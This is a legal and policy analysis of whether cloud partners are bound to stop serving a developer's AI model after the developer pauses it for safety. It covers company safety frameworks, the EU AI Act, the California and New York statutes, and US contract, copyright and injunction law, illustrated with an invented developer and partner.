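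## Safety policies, statutes and court remedies that could bind a partner

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each published a safety framework for powerful AI models, but these mainly govern models the companies develop themselves. None appears to require a company to stop offering another developer's model when that developer pauses it. A partner whose contract allows it to continue after a pause has legal reasons to be careful but few clear legal duties to stop.

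### The partners' own frameworks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft rates the risk from a model as low, medium, high or critical, and it must bring a high or critical rating down to medium before it deploys the model. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. This commitment depends on Microsoft's own findings about the models the framework covers.

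The framework covers another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original, or if a law such as the EU AI Act makes Microsoft responsible for it. Otherwise, Microsoft can apparently sell a GPT model without assessing it under the framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Microsoft's definition of a critical cyber risk is similar. If Microsoft had built Astra, it would have had to bring the rating down to medium before selling it, but OpenAI built the model, so the safeguards were apparently OpenAI's responsibility.

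Microsoft's wider governance programme, which applies to every model it deploys, may also cover this case. The company's revised internal standard has separate requirements for building and deploying AI, according to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026). Under the framework, Microsoft also promises an incident response when "we or others" identify a serious public safety risk. A warning from OpenAI might start that process, but Microsoft would still decide whether to turn the model off.

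Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without safeguards if, for example, it would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The framework makes no similar promise about Claude or GPT models on Bedrock. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to an international monitoring scheme, describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but it discusses applying the safety framework to Amazon's own Nova models.

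Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google. Offering Claude on Vertex AI might fit that definition. But the framework defines a frontier model as one whose abilities come close to or exceed those of "other Google models", and the word "other" only makes sense if the model is Google's.

Google can also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if competitors' similarly capable models are already publicly available with few safeguards. Microsoft likewise considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have. If one partner refused to honour a pause, other companies could therefore find it easier to justify releasing similar models.

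METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve companies, lists commitments to halt deployment as a usual component. The partners could extend these commitments to other companies' models fairly easily. Amazon, for instance, could promise to suspend any model on Bedrock within hours of a developer's safety notice and investigate afterwards. This would occasionally take a harmless model off sale, but AWS would not have to settle a technical argument first.

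### Whether the developers' policies cover partners

OpenAI has two main safety policies. It used the first, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to rate Astra in September 2026. It had already begun to rewrite that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The second, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how OpenAI complies with California and EU law. Microsoft has a policy with the same title.

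Under the second policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The policy applies to models that "OpenAI has deployed externally", which would naturally include a model that OpenAI supplies to Microsoft for sale. It is less clear whether the policy would cover a withheld model that Microsoft launched on its own, because OpenAI would not have deployed it.

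OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is broader. It describes external deployment as the stage when models "become available to people and organizations more broadly", whoever makes them available. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model reaches that stage. This would be a good basis for requiring Microsoft to wait for the review, but OpenAI can't bind Microsoft by publishing a blog post. Microsoft would have to agree, as it did when the companies set up their joint Deployment Safety Board.

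Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise sets out Anthropic's own commitments, and it binds a partner only if a contract includes its terms. Some of Anthropic's safety rules do apply on Bedrock. IT Brief Australia reports that Anthropic classified Claude Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them for safety. These rules concern monitoring and do not create a duty to stop using the model on request.

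AWS's testers also worked with Anthropic to strengthen Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned to Bedrock in 2026, according to *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* by AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog. When a request triggers the new safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is good evidence that AWS cooperates with Anthropic on safety, but Herzog doesn't say what AWS would have to do if it disagreed with Anthropic.

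A developer can also obtain rights against a partner's customers. Microsoft's terms for Foundry give xAI the right to enforce its acceptable use policy against customers who use its Grok models there, even though they buy from Microsoft. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a similar right that covered withdrawals, it could demand that customers stop using a model Microsoft was still selling, provided it knew who they were.

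### Training, modifying and selling a model under EU law

The EU AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. Article 3 defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A cloud company that offers Claude under Anthropic's name is therefore not normally Claude's provider. The Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines a distributor as a company that supplies an AI *system*, meaning a finished product, rather than a model on its own.

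The distinction matters because a provider must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

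A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it suggested a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its framework, which it revised partly to match the new regulations.

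Suppose Alder, the invented developer, trained Alder-3 with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and Harbour, its cloud partner, fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10²⁵. Harbour has used

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10²⁶) = 1/6

of the original compute. That is half of the Commission's one-third line, which for this model is 10²⁶ operations, so Harbour would probably not become the provider of the modified model on this ground.

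Harbour would count as a provider, however, if it couldn't find out how much compute Alder used. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then replaces the original compute with 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Harbour's fine-tuning used about 15 times that threshold. A close partner probably knows or can obtain the developer's compute figure, but a smaller company might become a provider only because the developer kept it secret.

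Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Harbour could train Alder-3 to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat that as a significant change in systemic risk, because the guide is only indicative. But only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and it has not ruled on the guide.

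Harbour could also have duties without modifying Alder-3. If it builds the model into an assistant and sells that under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system and has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. It would have many more duties if it sold the assistant for a use the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, although the EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

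The Commission's guidelines also cover a case very similar to a pause. If a developer clearly rules out any distribution or use of its model in the EU, and another company builds that model into a product and sells it there, the second company counts as the model's provider. OpenAI could therefore make it harder for Microsoft to sell products built on a withheld model in the EU by stating in writing that the model must not enter that market. Microsoft would then have to test and document the model itself, and it would struggle to summarise training data it had never seen.

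This works less well for a model that OpenAI has already sold in the EU and then withdraws. OpenAI is the model's provider because it placed it on the market, and the guidelines don't clearly transfer that role to a partner that keeps selling it. Article 93 allows the Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But if Microsoft ran the only remaining copies, the Commission's demand would go to OpenAI, which might be unable to carry it out.

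### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on the company that trains a model. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations of its own compute. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

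In the example, Harbour's version of Alder-3 is a frontier model because the law adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training. But Harbour itself used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is not a frontier developer on this account. Selling the model doesn't make Harbour one either.

| What Harbour does | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells Alder-3 unchanged, under Alder's name | Alder remains the provider | Alder has the duties |
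| Fine-tunes Alder-3 with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells the result | Probably not the model's provider; may be the provider of a product that uses it | Not a frontier developer on this account |
| Builds Alder-4, which Alder has barred from the EU, into a product sold there | Probably the model's provider | Not a frontier developer on this account |
| Trains and sells its own model, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations | The model's provider | A frontier developer |

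Going by the published figures for its own models, Microsoft may not be a frontier developer under this definition. The usual formula for training compute puts MAI-Thinking-1 far below 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training MAI-Base-2 would have passed that figure only if Microsoft had used more than 200 trillion pieces of text, about six times what it used for the smaller model. Microsoft may have larger models it hasn't described, and later training adds compute. Still, a company could hold a licence to some of the most powerful models and have no duties under SB 53.

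A partner may qualify as a frontier developer because of its own models. SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", without specifying whose model, so Google might have to publish one for a Claude model it offers on Vertex AI. The legislature probably meant only the developer's own models, since the duty to publish a framework is expressly about those, but no court has decided the point.

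New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act is much closer to SB 53 and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Its duties also fall on large developers, so it gives New York little power over a company that only hosts a model.

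Whether Illinois's SB 315 would bind a partner again depends on how it defines the responsible company. A duty on whoever trains a model would apply to Amazon for Nova but not for Claude, while a duty on whoever offers a model to the public would apply to Amazon for every model on Bedrock.

These laws are also of limited use to a developer whose partner refuses to stop. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so OpenAI could not use it to sue Microsoft. Those penalties are at most $1 million per violation. A developer could complain to a regulator, but the regulator would first have to find that the partner had broken a duty.

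### Liability to people who are harmed

A developer's permission doesn't protect a partner from other people's claims. If Harbour kept running Alder-3 after Alder's warning and a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue Harbour for negligence. The warning would help the hospital show that Harbour should have foreseen the attack. Harbour would answer that the criminal caused the damage and could have used other models to do the same thing.

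US courts have begun to consider such claims against large technology companies that did not sell the AI product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, alleging that Google had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against both companies to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

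Liability of this kind is probably the strongest legal restraint on a partner whose contract clearly permits it to continue. It also gives the developer a reason to make its warning specific and put it in writing. But a court considers liability only after the harm has happened.

### What a developer could claim

All five companies are American, so American law probably governs their contracts, although the contracts may require private arbitration. A developer could sue a partner for breach of contract, copyright infringement or misuse of trade secrets. All three claims depend heavily on the licence. If it plainly allows the partner to keep using a withdrawn model, the developer will probably lose, even if the model is dangerous.

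Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Alder would have to show that Harbour had promised to stop using the model, or that its permission had ended, and that Harbour kept using the model anyway. The usual remedy is money for Alder's losses, which wouldn't require Harbour to stop, so Alder would also ask for an injunction, a court order that Harbour stop using the model.

Copyright law appeals to developers because a court can order an infringer to stop and even to destroy its copies. But a licensee that breaks a licence term doesn't automatically infringe copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court considered players who used automated software in an online game, which the game's licence prohibited. It held that the players had broken a promise but stayed within their permission to copy the game, so they had not infringed the copyright.

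The wording of a safety clause could therefore decide the case. "Harbour may run Alder-3 until Alder sends a safety notice" limits Harbour's permission, so Harbour would have no licence after the notice. "Harbour will stop within a day of a safety notice" looks more like a separate promise, and breaking it might be only a breach of contract.

Microsoft has fought over this distinction before. Sun Microsystems had licensed its Java programming language to Microsoft and accused it of distributing an incompatible version. A judge ordered Microsoft to stop in November 1998. An appeals court set the order aside in August 1999 because the judge had not decided whether the compatibility terms limited the licence or were separate promises. In January 2000, more than two years into the dispute, the judge decided that they were promises but restored the order under California's unfair competition law.

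The law is also unsettled on whether anyone owns copyright in model weights. US copyright protects original works by human authors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author. A developer could argue that the weights result from its engineers' creative decisions about the data and the model's design. A partner could answer that an automatic process sets the weights and that they have a purely practical function. The partner's argument seems somewhat stronger, but *Thaler* doesn't settle the question.

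Copyright clearly protects inference code that people wrote. Running software normally means loading a copy into memory, which an appeals court treated as copying in *MAI Systems v. Peak* (1993). OpenAI could therefore bring a copyright claim if a partner kept running its code without permission. That claim would be less useful against Amazon, which runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock's own inference engine. Before a developer can sue over an American work, it must generally apply to register the work and get a decision from the Copyright Office, so it would be wise to register its code before any dispute.

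**Trade secret law** probably offers the better claim for weights, because it doesn't require a human author. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which fits the weights of a closed model well. A partner that received a secret honestly can still misuse it by breaching a duty to limit its use. So if Harbour's permission had ended, Alder could argue that every further use of the weights was a misuse of its secret.

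Harbour's best defence would again be that its licence still allowed the use. For training methods, it could add that its engineers were using general knowledge they had gained at work, which is usually lawful. Distillation is harder to challenge as misuse of a secret, because the developer willingly supplies the model's outputs and the law allows reverse engineering. The developer would do better to rely on a contract term against using those outputs to train other models.

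### How quickly a court could stop a partner

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes the same day. If the other side had no chance to respond, the order normally lasts at most 14 days. To keep the model off while the case continued, the developer would need a preliminary injunction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show that it was likely to win and to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

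The irreparable harm has to be the developer's own. A likely attack on hospitals would weigh heavily when the court considered the public interest, but Alder would still need to show that Harbour's conduct harmed Alder in a way money couldn't repair. It could point to the loss of secrecy or serious damage to its reputation. Harbour would reply that it already had the weights, that it was keeping them secure, and that thousands of customers depended on the model. A contract clause stating that a breach of a safety notice would cause irreparable harm would help Alder, though it wouldn't bind the judge.

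In *Waymo v. Uber*, the court took about eleven weeks to grant a preliminary injunction, which is quick for complex litigation but far too slow for an emergency. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had sued in February 2017 over files that a former engineer had taken. The injunction included an order to return the files.

A developer that wins its case may still not get a permanent injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court required judges to apply a similar test before granting one, and lower courts have extended this requirement to copyright cases. A judge could let Harbour keep using Alder-3 and order it to pay Alder, although this seems unlikely if Alder has good evidence of danger. If a judge did order Harbour to stop, Alder might still need a neutral expert to inspect the servers and confirm that Harbour had deleted the model, because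 Alder couldn't check this itself.

### What a partner could claim

A partner could also sue a developer for pausing a model. If Alder withdrew Alder-3 without the notice it had promised, Harbour could claim the profit it lost during the notice period. The claim might be modest, because Harbour would have to reduce its losses by moving customers to another model, and many commercial contracts cap damages. A developer may therefore reasonably decide to pause the model and pay the damages.

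An order to deliver a withheld model would undermine the pause. American courts usually order a party to carry out a contract only if money would not be an adequate remedy. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), a federal appeals court required Amoco to keep supplying propane because the buyer could not be sure of finding another long-term supply. Harbour could argue that a leading AI model is even harder to replace than propane, but Alder could point to the competing models that Harbour already sells.

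Alder would have other good arguments against an order to hand over the weights. A judge may refuse an order that would harm the public, and this one would be hard to reverse because Harbour could copy the weights as soon as it received them. Judges are especially reluctant to grant such an order before trial. For a halted model, Harbour would be asking the court to make Alder resume training, which would need constant supervision and technical decisions that judges are badly placed to make. The court would be much more likely to award money in that case.

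The dispute is different when the developer runs the service itself. If Anthropic turned off a Claude model in Foundry, Microsoft might seek a court order to restore it until a contractual notice period ended. The judge would have to weigh the disruption to customers against Anthropic's evidence that the model was dangerous. Most judges would probably hesitate to order a company to run a model it had credibly called unsafe.

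Contract law often excuses a company that can't perform because a new government rule forbids it, so Anthropic had a strong defence against any partner that complained about the Fable 5 export control. Anthropic has no general excuse of this kind when it decides on its own that a model is dangerous. It would need a safety exception in the contract or a persuasive reading of the other terms.

SB 53 might give a developer something close to a government order. The law requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published under that law, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available to a third party for use or copying, which seems to cover giving Microsoft the weights to sell. OpenAI could therefore argue that it can't lawfully deliver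 a model it has found too dangerous. Microsoft would object that OpenAI can't excuse a broken contract with a rule it wrote itself. No court has ruled on this argument, but it is a good reason for a developer to state in its framework that supplying a model to a partner counts as deployment.
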